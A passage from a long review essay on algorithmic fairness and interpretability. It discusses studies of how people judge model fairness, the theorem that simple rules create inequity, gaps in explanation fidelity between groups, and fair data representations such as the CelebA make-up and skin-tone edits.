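The recommendations and charts were also simulated rather than produced by a real model, so following them would not have made participants more accurate. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that was not significant. This comparison pools all the recommendations, so it doesn't show whether people were more sceptical of an AI when the chart marked it as highly biased.

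### Different verdicts on the same model

The theorems about extracting a metric rely on consistent verdicts, but several experiments suggest that people's reactions depend on how someone presents the model.

The cleanest test comes from Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman (2024), in *What do we even know about interpretability?* They wrote a single model in two logically equivalent forms. One was a list of alternative conditions, known as disjunctive normal form, and the other was a points score. A lender's rule could look like either of these:

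- Approve if the applicant has a steady job and savings, or a steady job and no defaults, or savings and no defaults.
- Give one point each for a steady job, savings and no defaults. Approve with two points or more.

The two rules approve the same people, and most readers would call both interpretable. Yet participants relied more on the points score and made more serious errors with it. When Skirzynski and colleagues made the score look more complicated by using fractional weights, people behaved much as they did with the list of conditions. The experiment was about reliance, not fairness, so it doesn't prove that an arbiter would accept one form and reject the other. But it undermines the idea that a model is either readable or not, regardless of its form.

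People's opinion of a judgement also depends on whether they think a person or a model made it. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed people identical assessments of loan applicants and attributed them either to a statistical model or to a human analyst. Participants rated the model's assessments as less fair and less interpretable. They judged a human who was biased against women about as favourably as an unbiased algorithm. However, a separate study by Schöffer found that people tended to view automated decisions more favourably than human ones. Another of Schöffer's studies found that people thought better of a system the more information they received about it, which a dishonest developer could exploit.

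*My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to the arbiter's task because its participants, unlike those above, had to choose between whole models. More than 1,500 people took part, 1,326 of them in the main experiment. They chose which of two models should invest their money, or a client's, after seeing how much each had earned for men and for women. In one pairing, a fair model returned 50% to everybody, and a biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women, for a higher average of 60%.

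The figures showed the unfairness directly, so participants didn't have to find a proxy or understand how either model worked. How much they cared about the unfairness varied. Women chose the fairer model more often than men did, and people tolerated more bias when they were investing for themselves than for a client. Presentation had an effect here too, with participants choosing the fair model more often when they read the figures in a sentence than when they saw them in a bar chart. In another experiment, Gaba and colleagues labelled one model as biased, and people avoided it even when it was the fairer of the two.

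The four premises therefore don't rule out an arbiter who recognises that a model is unfair, has full power to reject it, and still accepts it for its higher returns. Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the arbiter as someone who rejects what is unfair, but a lender who appoints an arbiter from its own staff can't assume that person will do so. The label experiment also suggests that people may reject a fair model because someone else has called it biased, in which case the arbiter adds nothing.

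### Rejecting one prediction

In most experiments on explanations, people act as decision-makers who can overrule the model on one case at a time. The model stays in use when they do this, whereas rejecting it requires evidence of a pattern across cases.

The experiment by Goyal and colleagues illustrates the difference. In each set of ten applicants, the model approved three of the five men and two of the five women. A participant who overrode the model only to approve one more woman would have approved equal numbers of men and women. But participants saw applicants one at a time, so they could not compare the rejected women to decide which one to approve. For an arbiter, the same ten predictions would be very weak evidence against the model, because a model that approves half of all men and half of all women will still approve more men than women in about 38% of such samples. Approval rates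 for thousands of applicants would be better evidence, and they do not require an explanation.

An explanation that helps people recognise an unfair model may not help them decide which predictions to overrule. In *On the Relationship Between Explanations, Fairness Perceptions, and Decisions*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022) proposed that an explanation changes how fair people think the AI is, which then changes how often they follow it. If the explanation gives them the wrong impression, they will follow bad advice or overrule good advice. They found that earlier studies had each covered only part of this process.

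Schöffer's dissertation (the same researcher, under the German spelling) followed up with an online experiment in which people saw short biographies and an AI's guess at whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Some explanations revealed that the AI relied on gendered information and others did not. Participants' willingness to overrule the AI depended on which kind they saw, and the two kinds had opposite effects on the fairness of the final decisions. According to Goyal and colleagues, explanations that highlighted gender made people see the AI as less fair, and people who saw it as less fair overruled it more, even when this made the outcome less fair. The explanations therefore changed how much people trusted the AI but did not necessarily help them pick out its unfair predictions.

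A more direct approach is for software to flag suspicious predictions and send them, along with a reason, to a person. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) presents IFAC, a system that does this in two stages.

IFAC starts by searching for groups that the classifier treats unusually badly. Suppose the classifier predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree, but for only 40% of other people with that degree. This 50-point difference marks the group as at risk of discrimination. IFAC keeps a rule like this only if the difference is statistically significant and if people outside the group would more often get the opposite prediction.

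If an individual belongs to such a group, IFAC then compares that person with similar people in the training data. It finds the ten most similar members of a favoured group, such as white men, and the ten most similar people outside it. If the share with a good outcome is more than 30 points higher among the first ten, IFAC treats the prediction as unfair. What happens next also depends on how confident the classifier is:

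| | Classifier is confident | Classifier is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction passes the fairness check | Keep it | Withhold it |
| Prediction fails the fairness check | Withhold it | Reverse it |

A person reviews the withheld cases. Lenders et al. describe two Black women in their thirties who worked in management and were predicted by the classifier to have low incomes. Most of the similar white men had high incomes. Many of the men compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might reasonably let the prediction stand. The men compared with the second woman matched her on education and hours, which would be a good reason to overrule the prediction.

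Lenders and colleagues tested IFAC on American income data with a target of withholding about 20% of predictions. A standard system that withholds only uncertain predictions reached 83% accuracy on the rest, against 80% for IFAC and 78% for a classifier that withholds nothing. But the share of high earners the standard system wrongly classed as low earners differed by 40 percentage points between the best-treated and worst-treated groups. IFAC reduced this gap to 20 points. The improvement was smaller on a dataset of criminal defendants from Wisconsin.

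Because IFAC compares outcomes by group, it can detect discrimination whether the classifier uses race itself or a proxy, and the reviewer doesn't have to know which colleges admit only women. The rules it finds could also help an arbiter, since each describes a pattern across many people. But Lenders and colleagues did not test the system with reviewers and leave user studies to future work. Reviewers never see the predictions that IFAC reverses. The explanation also works by drawing attention to the applicant's race and sex, which a fair representation is meant to hide.

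### Authority and alternatives

Participants in Gaba's experiments always had a second model to choose, but a real lender may not. Goyal and colleagues point out that an organisation may have only limited access to a model that someone else built, or may be able to fix its bias only superficially. An arbiter who finds such a model unfair can recommend going back to unaided human decisions, but those may be no fairer.

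The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more with the authority to overrule a system than with the alternatives to it. Article 14 requires high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but an applicant who receives one can contest that decision but cannot reject the model. Lenders and colleagues observe that the legislation gives little detail on how oversight should work in practice. These provisions were originally due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission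 proposed postponing the oversight requirements to December 2027 at the latest.

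## Does making a model simple enough to check make it less fair?

An arbiter who can't trust explanations of a complicated model could insist on one simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved that under certain assumptions, every simple rule for ranking applicants has a more detailed alternative that selects better applicants and more applicants from the disadvantaged group. People expect simple models to be less accurate, but often hope they will be fairer.

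### A lender that drops a question

Suppose a lender can fund 100 loans and has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In both groups, 80% of applicants with a steady job would repay, compared with 40% of those without one. But 75% of group A have a steady job, while only 25% of group B do.

If the lender knows who has a steady job, knowing an applicant's group adds nothing. Now suppose it simplifies its form by dropping the question about jobs. The expected repayment rates become

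Group A: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

Group B: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%

A lender that cares only about repayment now has a reason to look at group membership.

| Rule for choosing 100 borrowers | Would repay | From group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone with a steady job | 80% | 25% |
| Ignore jobs and choose at random | 60% | 50% |
| Ignore jobs and approve group A | 70% | 0% |
| Approve group B applicants with steady jobs, then choose at random from everyone else | 63% | 57% |

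If the lender starts by choosing applicants at random, it can raise repayment to 70% by excluding group B entirely. It could instead improve both columns by approving the 25 group B applicants with steady jobs before drawing lots. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that both kinds of change are possible much more generally.

### The theorem and its assumptions

A simple rule, as they define it, sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some features and leaves the rest open, as in "steady job, no defaults, any income". Everyone in a cell gets the same score, the cell's average value of f, the quality the lender cares about. The lender approves cells from the highest score down until it reaches its quota. At least one cell must combine people with different values of f. The definition covers decision trees and rules that use only a few features.

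Efficiency is the average f of the people approved, and equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group, here B. The theorems rest on four assumptions:

- Group has no effect on f once all the other features are known.
- Group A is more heavily represented at every step up in quality. If f(x) > f(x′), then μ(x, A)/μ(x, B) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, B), where μ is the share of the population with those features in that group.
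- Every combination of features occurs in both groups.
- Different combinations of features have different values of f, and averages over different sets of applicants never coincide by chance. (The round numbers in the lending example break this assumption, but a tiny adjustment would fix that.)

The first theorem states that for every simple rule there is another rule that is at least as good on efficiency and equity at every quota, and better on both at some quota. The proof constructs this better rule by ranking strong group B applicants higher or weak group A applicants lower. Sometimes it must move only a random fraction of a set of identical applicants.

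Under the second theorem, if a rule ignores group and puts people of different quality in the same cell, splitting its cells by group increases efficiency and reduces equity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a field experiment by Agan and Starr, racial disparities in callbacks grew after such laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record relied more on race.

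Group membership can even predict success better than a real qualification. Suppose two groups are the same size and success requires any two of three qualifications. Each qualification is held by 90% of group A and 10% of group B, and the qualifications are independent within each group. An employer can check only one thing about each applicant and will hire half of them. If it hires those with a given qualification, 91% will succeed, compared with 97% if it hires group A, even though group membership itself has no effect on success.

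### Is the more detailed rule really fairer?

In the lending example, the rule that improves on random choice has to use group membership, which may be illegal if the groups are races or genders. Using every feature except group doesn't give the same improvement, because approving everyone with a steady job halves group B's share of the loans. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar example where a simple rule has better equity than the fully detailed one at an important quota. The first theorem therefore doesn't imply that replacing a decision tree with a black box would make lending fairer.

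Under the theorem, any increase in group B's share also counts as an improvement, even beyond parity. Random choice approves half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity and equality of opportunity. The supposedly better rule approves 57% of group B and 43% of group A. Among people who would repay, it approves 66% of group B and 43% of group A. An applicant from group B with a steady job is certain to get a loan, while an equally reliable applicant from group A has a 43% chance, which violates individual fairness under any metric based on the likelihood of repayment. Switching to this rule therefore makes the lender less fair by all three standards, though someone who thinks group B is owed compensation for its disadvantage may still prefer it.

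Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, objects to the equity measure on different grounds, arguing that a perfectly accurate classifier ought to count as perfectly fair. Agarwal's alternative adds up four error rates:

Unfairness = α·FN(B) + β·FP(A) + γ·FN(A) + δ·FP(B), with γ ≤ α and δ ≤ β

FN is the share of good applicants whom the lender rejects, and FP is the share of bad applicants whom it accepts. Errors that hurt group B count at least as much as the same errors against group A. With this measure, Agarwal proves that every simple rule has an alternative that is both fairer and more accurate. The proof does not assume that group A is better represented at each step up in quality, but the alternative still relies on group membership. Agarwal notes that if all four weights are equal, improving fairness is the same as improving accuracy, so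 the theorem's fairness claim adds little to its accuracy claim.

The second theorem depends on the form that disadvantage takes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which group A has the higher average quality overall, 0.182 against 0.174, but group B has the higher average both among people with a certain feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among those without it (0.050 against 0.047). Adding group membership to a rule that uses only that feature therefore helps group B. So simplification does not always create a reason to discriminate against the group with the lower average.

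Both theorems are about lost information. In their general form, they apply to any rule that ignores group and gives the same score to people of different quality, even if the rule is too complicated to read. Almost every real lender gives the same score to some people of different quality, because it never has all the relevant facts. The theorems do not cover linear models, which add up weighted features and are among the most common models called interpretable. Whether similar results hold for them is an open question.

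### What an arbiter gains from simplicity

Agarwal acknowledges the usual argument for simple models, that auditors can more easily find and correct unfairness in them. The theorems don't account for this benefit, because they compare a simple rule with a better one that somebody could build, whereas an arbiter has to judge the rule a lender did build, which may contain mistakes or a contrived proxy. A lender has fewer places to hide a proxy in a decision tree with six branches. But participants in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues overlooked a proxy in a short, accurate chart, so an arbiter may still miss one in a readable model.

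Deleting a feature can also make a model fairer, depending on what the feature contributes. If zip code doesn't help predict repayment once the other features are known, and matters only because it reveals race, removing it loses no information about repayment. Kleinberg and Mullainathan would not count this as simplification. Removing the question about steady jobs is different because having a steady job does predict repayment. It raises group B's share of the loans from 25% to 50%, but it also prevents the most reliable applicants in group B from showing that they are reliable. An arbiter who wants to delete a feature therefore needs to know whether it predicts the outcome or only identifies the group.

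Experiments don't show a consistent pattern either. Ferry and colleagues describe a study that varied the number of features available to a classifier and measured demographic parity and equality of opportunity. The results depended on how the protected attribute, the other features and the outcome were correlated. Ferry and colleagues add that finding the best simple model that also meets a fairness constraint often takes a lot of computation.

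### Who gets the readable decision?

A lender could compromise by using simple rules for some applicants and a black box for the rest. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) studied these hybrid models in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*. In one example, trained on COMPAS, the rules predict that defendants aged 30 or over with at most three prior crimes will not reoffend, and that those aged 24 to 30 with more than five will. A black box handles everyone else, so no defendant under 24 gets a readable decision.

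To measure such differences, Jabbar Zare and colleagues define a group's interpretability coverage as the share of its members whom the readable part handles. The interpretability coverage disparity is the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups:

ICD = max IC(p) − min IC(p), where IC(p) = (members of group p handled by the rules) / (all members of group p)

If the rules handle 70% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants, the disparity is 0.30. A model that sends everyone to the black box has a disparity of zero, so the disparity means little unless we also know what share of all defendants the rules handle.

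The researchers trained thousands of models with four methods on COMPAS and two American datasets on income and employment, and kept those with close to the best accuracy. In several cases the disparity in coverage between groups approached 1, meaning the rules handled nearly everyone in one group and almost no one in another. The disparity was usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. With one method on COMPAS, the rules generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of other racial groups. Chance also played a considerable part, since models of similar accuracy often differed in whether they used a rule or the black box for a particular person.

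On COMPAS, capping the disparity at 0.05 during training substantially reduced it on new data, with almost no change in accuracy. Outcomes sometimes became fairer as well. Among the most transparent models from one method, tightening the cap on the disparity between men and women from 0.25 to 0.05 reduced the average gap in equality of opportunity from about 0.25 to 0.18, and the gap in demographic parity from about 0.22 to 0.16. Improvements elsewhere were smaller or inconsistent, and the cap did not make individual assignments less arbitrary.

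The better-covered group may not be better off. An arbiter can check the decisions its members get, but those decisions come from coarse rules of the kind that Kleinberg and Mullainathan criticise. Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave open whether more coverage helps people understand decisions, which they say future user studies should establish. The problem is clearer for an arbiter, who can learn little from the rules about how the model treats a group if most of that group goes to the black box.

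### Whose explanations are accurate?

If the lender keeps a black box for everyone, it can explain its decisions with a simpler model that imitates the black box. Fidelity is the rate at which the two models agree. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared fidelity between groups for four explanation methods and four datasets.

The largest gap was for LIME, a popular method that fits a simple formula around each prediction. When it explained a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, its fidelity was 21.4 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than for students overall. On income data, its fidelity for men and women differed by 20.6 points. However, for predictions of deaths in intensive care and of reoffending, fidelity for the worst-served group was less than one point below average.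 The worst-served group was not always the minority. Explanations that used fewer features are easier to read, but they tended to have larger gaps.

These gaps can mislead an arbiter about the model's fairness. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the demographic parity gap in the imitation differs from the gap in the original by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors:

gap(E) − gap(B) = mean(E − B) for group 1 − mean(E − B) for group 0

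Here B is the black box's output and E is the imitation's. Suppose the black box approves 50% of men and 40% of women, while the imitation approves 50% of men and 48% of women. The arbiter sees a gap of two percentage points when the real one is ten. The imitation misstates the gap when its errors lean in one direction for one group, which can happen even if its average fidelity is high.

Balagopalan and colleagues tried several remedies. Giving extra weight to cases that LIME's formulas had got wrong reduced but did not eliminate the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups in the data used to train decision-tree explanations mostly didn't help. Limiting the intensive-care models to ten features that revealed almost nothing about a patient's sex was more promising. Gaps in the rate of agreement fell to 0.6 points or less, although larger gaps remained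 in how well the explanations ranked patients.

They also simulated an admissions officer who relies on such explanations. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in accuracy between decisions about men and women, which amounted to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. The simulation assumed that explanations influence admissions officers as they had influenced participants in a study of a different task, so it illustrates a possible harm but doesn't show that it occurs.

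Later work extended these comparisons to language models. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) used pairs of sentences that differ only in gender, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence about a man. It examined whether explanations were equally faithful, simple and stable under small changes to the input for both sentences. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes asking a model to justify a decision and then the opposite decision in the same case. If the two justifications are nearly identical for one group but not for another, the first group's explanations depend less on what the model decided.

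Explanations can also be more useful to some applicants than to others. Ferry and colleagues cite research on explanations that tell rejected applicants what to change. It found that some groups had to make more effort than others to get a loan. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* adds that even when explanations give features equal weight across groups, members of those groups may not be able to understand and act on them equally well.

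*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) traced the causes of such differences in explanations written by language models. Faithfulness differed because the models made mistakes about certain feature values that were more common in some groups. The protected attribute itself was the main cause of differences in tone and in which features the explanations mentioned. Hiding the attribute from the language model might therefore make the tone more equal, but it would not correct the mistakes.

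## Fair representations that look like the original data

Short rules and explanations are meant to make a model readable, but researchers can also make the data readable after an algorithm has altered it to be fair. In *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain*, Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas (2018) proposed translating each person's data into a fair version in the same format. A photograph becomes an altered photograph, and a table row with columns for education and marital status becomes another row with the same columns. People can check whether a classifier's decisions are fair even when it uses a latent embedding, but an altered photograph may also let them see how the algorithm made those decisions fair.

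Quadrianto and colleagues give the example of an employer who screens job applications that include photographs. The photographs reveal gender, so one might use an image generator to turn every woman into a man. They ask who gets to choose that direction over the opposite one, and would prefer to move both groups towards a middle ground. But nobody has a collection of middle-ground photographs for an algorithm to learn from. A photograph is fair or unfair only with respect to the task someone uses it for.

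### Splitting a face into two parts

The method therefore starts from an assumption about how the data divide:

φ(x) = φ(x̃) + φ(x̂)

Here x is the original, x̃ is the fair version and x̂ is the residual, the part that depends on the protected attribute. The function φ converts a photograph or a table row into a list of features. For photographs, φ comes from an existing image-recognition network. A new network learns to produce x̃ from x. The fair version should contain no information about gender, and the residual should contain as much as possible.

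To measure this, Quadrianto and colleagues use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which compares two tables of similarities. One table, K, records how alike each pair of people is in their data. The other, L, records how alike they are in the protected attribute. If pairs who are alike in one table tend to be alike in the other, the data depend on the attribute. For N people, the estimate is

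HSIC = tr(HKHL) / (N − 1)²

where H subtracts averages from the rows and columns of a table, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the result. The similarity between two people with features a and b is exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Since the calculation needs only similarities, it also works for race, age or several attributes at once.

Suppose the data cover two men and two women, all of whom deserve an interview, and the only feature is whether a person wears lipstick. Both women wear it and neither man does. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the similarity be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

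| Who wears lipstick in the altered data | HSIC of altered data and gender | HSIC of residual and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Only the women (no change) | 0.44 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0.44 |
| No one | 0 | 0.44 |
| One man and one woman | 0 | 0.11 |

The network learns by minimising three penalties together:

Loss = prediction error + λ₁‖x − x̃‖² + λ₂[HSIC(fair version, S) − HSIC(residual, S)]

The prediction error keeps x̃ useful for predicting the outcome, and the middle term keeps it close to the original data. The bracket trains the network to hide the protected attribute S and to change only what is related to S. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance these terms.

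In the example, the bracket equals −0.44 if everyone wears lipstick or no one does, but only −0.11 for the even mix. With a yes-or-no feature, then, the bracket favours making one group look like the other and has no preference about the direction. (If lipstick came in degrees, giving everyone half as much would do equally well, which is closer to the middle ground that Quadrianto and colleagues wanted.)

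Both HSIC terms cover only people with the positive outcome, because the aim is equality of opportunity. This is a weaker requirement than the full independence that usually defines a fair representation. The representation can still reveal gender among everyone else, and it may not satisfy demographic parity.

### Results on incomes and faces

Quadrianto and colleagues tested the method on Adult, a census dataset of 45,222 Americans, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. They also used CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no tags such as "smiling". No public data on job applications with photographs existed, so they used the tag "attractive" as a stand-in for an interview invitation. Gender was the protected attribute in both datasets.

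| Data | Version | Accuracy (%) | Opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | Original | 85.1 | 9.2 |
| | Readable fair version | 84.2 | 5.6 |
| | Latent embedding | 81.8 | 5.9 |
| CelebA photographs | Original | 80.6 | 33.8 |
| | Readable fair version | 79.4 to 80.3 | 18.7 to 23.8 |
| CelebA tags | Original | 79.1 | 39.9 |
| | Readable fair version | 75.9 | 12.4 |

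On Adult, the readable rows were more accurate than the latent embedding and about as fair, though the fairness gaps varied by two points or more either way between repeats. An older method leaves the data unchanged and builds the fairness constraint into the classifier. Its solver failed in four of the ten repeats, but it reached a gap of 1.8 points at 85.0% accuracy, so a lender who wants only fair decisions might prefer it. The advantage of altering the data is that other people can read or reuse the result.

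The altered rows showed that in all ten repeats, the network learned that "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's gender, without being given this link, and reduced the number of wives. It left race largely unchanged. An auditor could inspect these edits and find them reasonable.

On CelebA, the gap narrowed partly because the classifier recognised fewer of the women with the "attractive" tag. At the best setting for photographs, the share it recognised rose from 57.0% to 65.6% for men but fell from 90.8% to 84.3% for women, and the fall for women accounts for more than two-fifths of the reduction in the gap. With tags, the fall for women contributed much less, because the figure for men rose from 50.9% to 74.8% while the figure for women fell by only 3.6 points.

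A preliminary test on a third dataset, Diversity in Faces, involved predicting people's age group. Accuracy rose from 52.9% to 60.3%, and the opportunity gap between men and women fell from 27.2 points to 9.9. The visible changes were to people's noses, and it is not obvious why these should make age prediction fairer to men or women.

### The men in lipstick

The tags show most clearly how the network closed the gap. Quadrianto and colleagues looked at 647 men tagged "attractive" whom the classifier had originally missed but now recognised. The network had given 641 of them heavy make-up and 639 lipstick, and had removed a five o'clock shadow from 215. It changed the women very little.

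The photographs led to the same conclusion. The network coloured men's lips and altered the area around their eyes. It often made the same changes to women without prominent lipstick, which Quadrianto and colleagues connect with the drop in women's results. To get more realistic pictures, they also fed the altered tags to the image generator StarGAN, which drew each person with the new features.

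The toy example suggests why the network added make-up to men instead of removing it from women. Either change would make lipstick independent of gender. But lipstick was common among the women whom CelebA's annotators had tagged as attractive, so adding it to attractive men preserved a feature that the classifier could use. In effect, the network kept the association between make-up and attractiveness and extended it to men. A different remedy would have been to stop treating make-up as evidence of attractiveness.

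One can defend the result on the grounds that the altered record is only an input for a classifier and doesn't have to be a realistic picture of the person. All 647 men also had the "attractive" tag in the original data, so by that measure the corrections were right. But this group includes only men for whom the alteration helped. Accuracy over the whole test set fell by 3.2 points, so the alterations must have made more predictions wrong than they corrected. The tags are also matters of opinion, and a dataset in which annotators call about 70% of women and 30% of men attractive is a questionable basis for deciding whom to interview.

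The usefulness of the altered data depends on who sees them. An arbiter learns that the system associates attractiveness with make-up, which is a good reason to reject the system. A latent embedding with the same opportunity gap would have concealed this. A company that received only the altered data would wrongly conclude that nearly all of these successful men wear lipstick. Wang and colleagues hoped that companies would explore readable fair data for useful correlations, but here the algorithm would have created the most striking one.

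### Null-sampling

Two of the original researchers returned to the problem with new colleagues. In *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) argued that simply adding a fair part to an unfair part cannot capture how gender affects a face. They used an invertible network, whose output can always be turned back into the exact input. Correction vectors, another kind of readable fair representation, also use such networks.

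1. The network f converts a photograph x into a list of numbers, z, of the same length. For the small colour photographs in the experiments, that is 12,288 numbers.
2. A fixed split divides the list into a large part, z_u, and a very small part, z_b.
3. An adversary tries to predict gender from z_u, and training changes f to make it fail. Since an invertible network can't discard anything, the information about gender has to move into z_b.
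4. Another part of the training objective pulls the average of every number towards zero, so that zero becomes a neutral value.
5. After training, one replaces z_b with zeros and runs the network backwards:

x_u = f⁻¹([z_u, 0])

The result is a photograph with the gender information neutralised. Zeroing z_u and keeping z_b instead gives a picture of what the network encodes as gender.

Because the network is invertible, running x_u forwards through it returns exactly z_u and the zeros. The picture therefore contains the same information as the numbers from which a classifier learns, although a person inspecting it may not notice everything.

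The results depended on the size of z_b. When z_b had one or three numbers, the method did nothing useful. With five or ten, a classifier reached 84% accuracy and a demographic parity gap of 12 points. With fifty, accuracy fell to 68% and the gap grew to 27 points, presumably because zeroing that many numbers also destroyed information about the outcome.

### Learning from badly biased data

Kehrenberg and colleagues took on a harder task than the 2018 experiments. The outcome to predict was smiling, and they built training sets from CelebA in which everyone of one gender was smiling and no one of the other was. A classifier trained on this data can't tell smiling from gender, and an algorithm that removes gender will also remove smiling.

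Their solution requires a second collection of photographs, the representative set, which resembles the population the classifier will be used on. It has labels for gender but not for smiling. Because it includes both smiling and unsmiling men and women, the network can learn what gender looks like separately from smiling. The network then cleans the biased training set, and an ordinary classifier learns to recognise smiles from the cleaned version. Similarly, a mortgage lender sees repayments only from people it approved, but might get demographic information about a wider population from a census.

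The classifiers then faced ordinary photographs, with these results:

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, original photographs | 61% | 63 points |
| Earlier method for removing bias | 52% | 0 points |
| Null-sampling with an invertible network | 83% | 10 points |
| Null-sampling with an autoencoder | 82% | 5 points |

The earlier method achieved perfect parity only because its predictions were little better than chance. An autoencoder compresses an image and then reconstructs it. In this version, the reconstruction step receives the person's gender separately, and null-sampling replaces that information with zeros. The autoencoder had half the gap of the invertible network at almost the same accuracy, but its pictures were far less readable. When Kehrenberg and colleagues reversed the bias in the training set, the gaps were 33 points for the invertible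 network, 16 for the autoencoder and 75 for the ordinary network.

These are large improvements on a problem that ordinary training fails to solve, but the problem was artificial and much of the improvement came from the representative set. To build such a set, a lender would need data on people it has never served, in the same format as its own records. On training data with moderate bias, null-sampling made the decisions fairer with a small loss of accuracy.

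In another experiment, Kehrenberg and colleagues trained both networks to remove colour from pictures of letters, clothing and Japanese characters, then applied them to coloured digits. The invertible network left some colour behind but kept the shapes almost intact. The autoencoder sometimes changed one digit into another, so a person who saw only the altered image could not know which digit the original showed.

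### Skin tone changed along with gender

The invertible network's faces had a different problem. When the network made men's faces gender-neutral, their skin became lighter in the examples that Kehrenberg and colleagues highlight. When it did the same to women's faces, their glasses often disappeared. Hairstyles and make-up also changed.

The labels marked only gender, but the network can put anything that differs on average between the men and the women in CelebA into z_b. Kehrenberg and colleagues think that removing make-up is arguably desirable, since make-up reveals gender, but changing skin tone is harder to defend. An employer who adopted the method to treat women fairly would be lightening the skin of male applicants in images.

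Kehrenberg and colleagues present this as an argument for their approach, because the problem is visible in a photograph but would not be in a latent embedding. That is true, but somebody still has to notice the problem and fix it, and Kehrenberg and colleagues acknowledge that readability gives them no better control over what the network learns.

Neither team tested whether anyone would notice the changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe them as "easily examinable by human auditors", but their main evaluation measured the accuracy and fairness of classifiers, as did the 2018 evaluation. The researchers themselves identified the changes in lipstick and skin tone. An auditor might well notice lipstick on a man more easily than participants in the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues noticed a women's college. But an auditor could mistake a slight change in skin tone for a difference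 in lighting unless they compared many pairs of photographs and were thinking about race while studying gender.

### Newer image generators

Image generators have improved a lot since 2020, but they still learn from photographs which features go together. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used StyleGAN3, which generates realistic faces, to find which changes would make a classifier label a person in CelebA as a man. The changes included removing make-up, lipstick and wavy hair. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) describes a similar failure, in which editing an image to make a woman look older can also make her look like a man.

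Diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise, have the same tendency. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), changing the "male" tag altered people's make-up but not the length of their hair, because CelebA includes men with long hair. Bearded women are rare in CelebA, and when the researchers tried to add beards to women, the model left the faces unchanged. This creates a new difficulty for an auditor, who can see lipstick on a man but has nothing to see when an edit fails.

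Several methods try to separate gender from the features that accompany it. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) edits only the regions of a picture that an attribute directly concerns. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) fixes a person's sex and draws hair colour from its distribution in the whole population rather than its distribution within that sex. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) leaves the real photographs unchanged and adds synthetic ones, such as pictures of blond men, to weaken the correlation in the training data. In each case, somebody has to decide beforehand which correlation to break. That is easy enough for hair colour, but the dispute about lipstick is over whether it is part of gender or only accompanies it.

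Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) faced this decision in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, when they set out to make pairs of faces that differ only in sex. They used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions. It tended to remove make-up when it altered feminine features. Rejecting every such picture would have left too few, so they allowed make-up to change, while noting that it isn't a sex characteristic. Five annotators then judged each pair, after which only 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA and 144 of 632 from another collection remained. Five other annotators checked the remaining pairs and found that the sex had changed correctly in about 97% of those from CelebA.

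This is some evidence that people can judge altered faces and that their judgment is needed, since about two-thirds of the CelebA edits failed. But the annotators checked the pictures against a written list of features, and did not have to use them to work out whether a classifier was fair.

Even perfect pairs would not settle that question. Jung, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to give the same answer to both faces in a pair. The share of CelebA pairs with different answers fell from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the largest gap between men and women in the classifier's rates of correct and mistaken predictions rose from 47 percentage points to 51. They attribute this to features such as hair length, which is correlated with sex but not caused by it, so a correct edit leaves it unchanged. A classifier can rely on hair length, treat both faces in every pair alike, and still disadvantage one sex.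 An arbiter who saw only the pairs would find nothing wrong. The gap narrowed when the researchers also trained the classifier to depend less on such features.

### Clear pictures or complete removal

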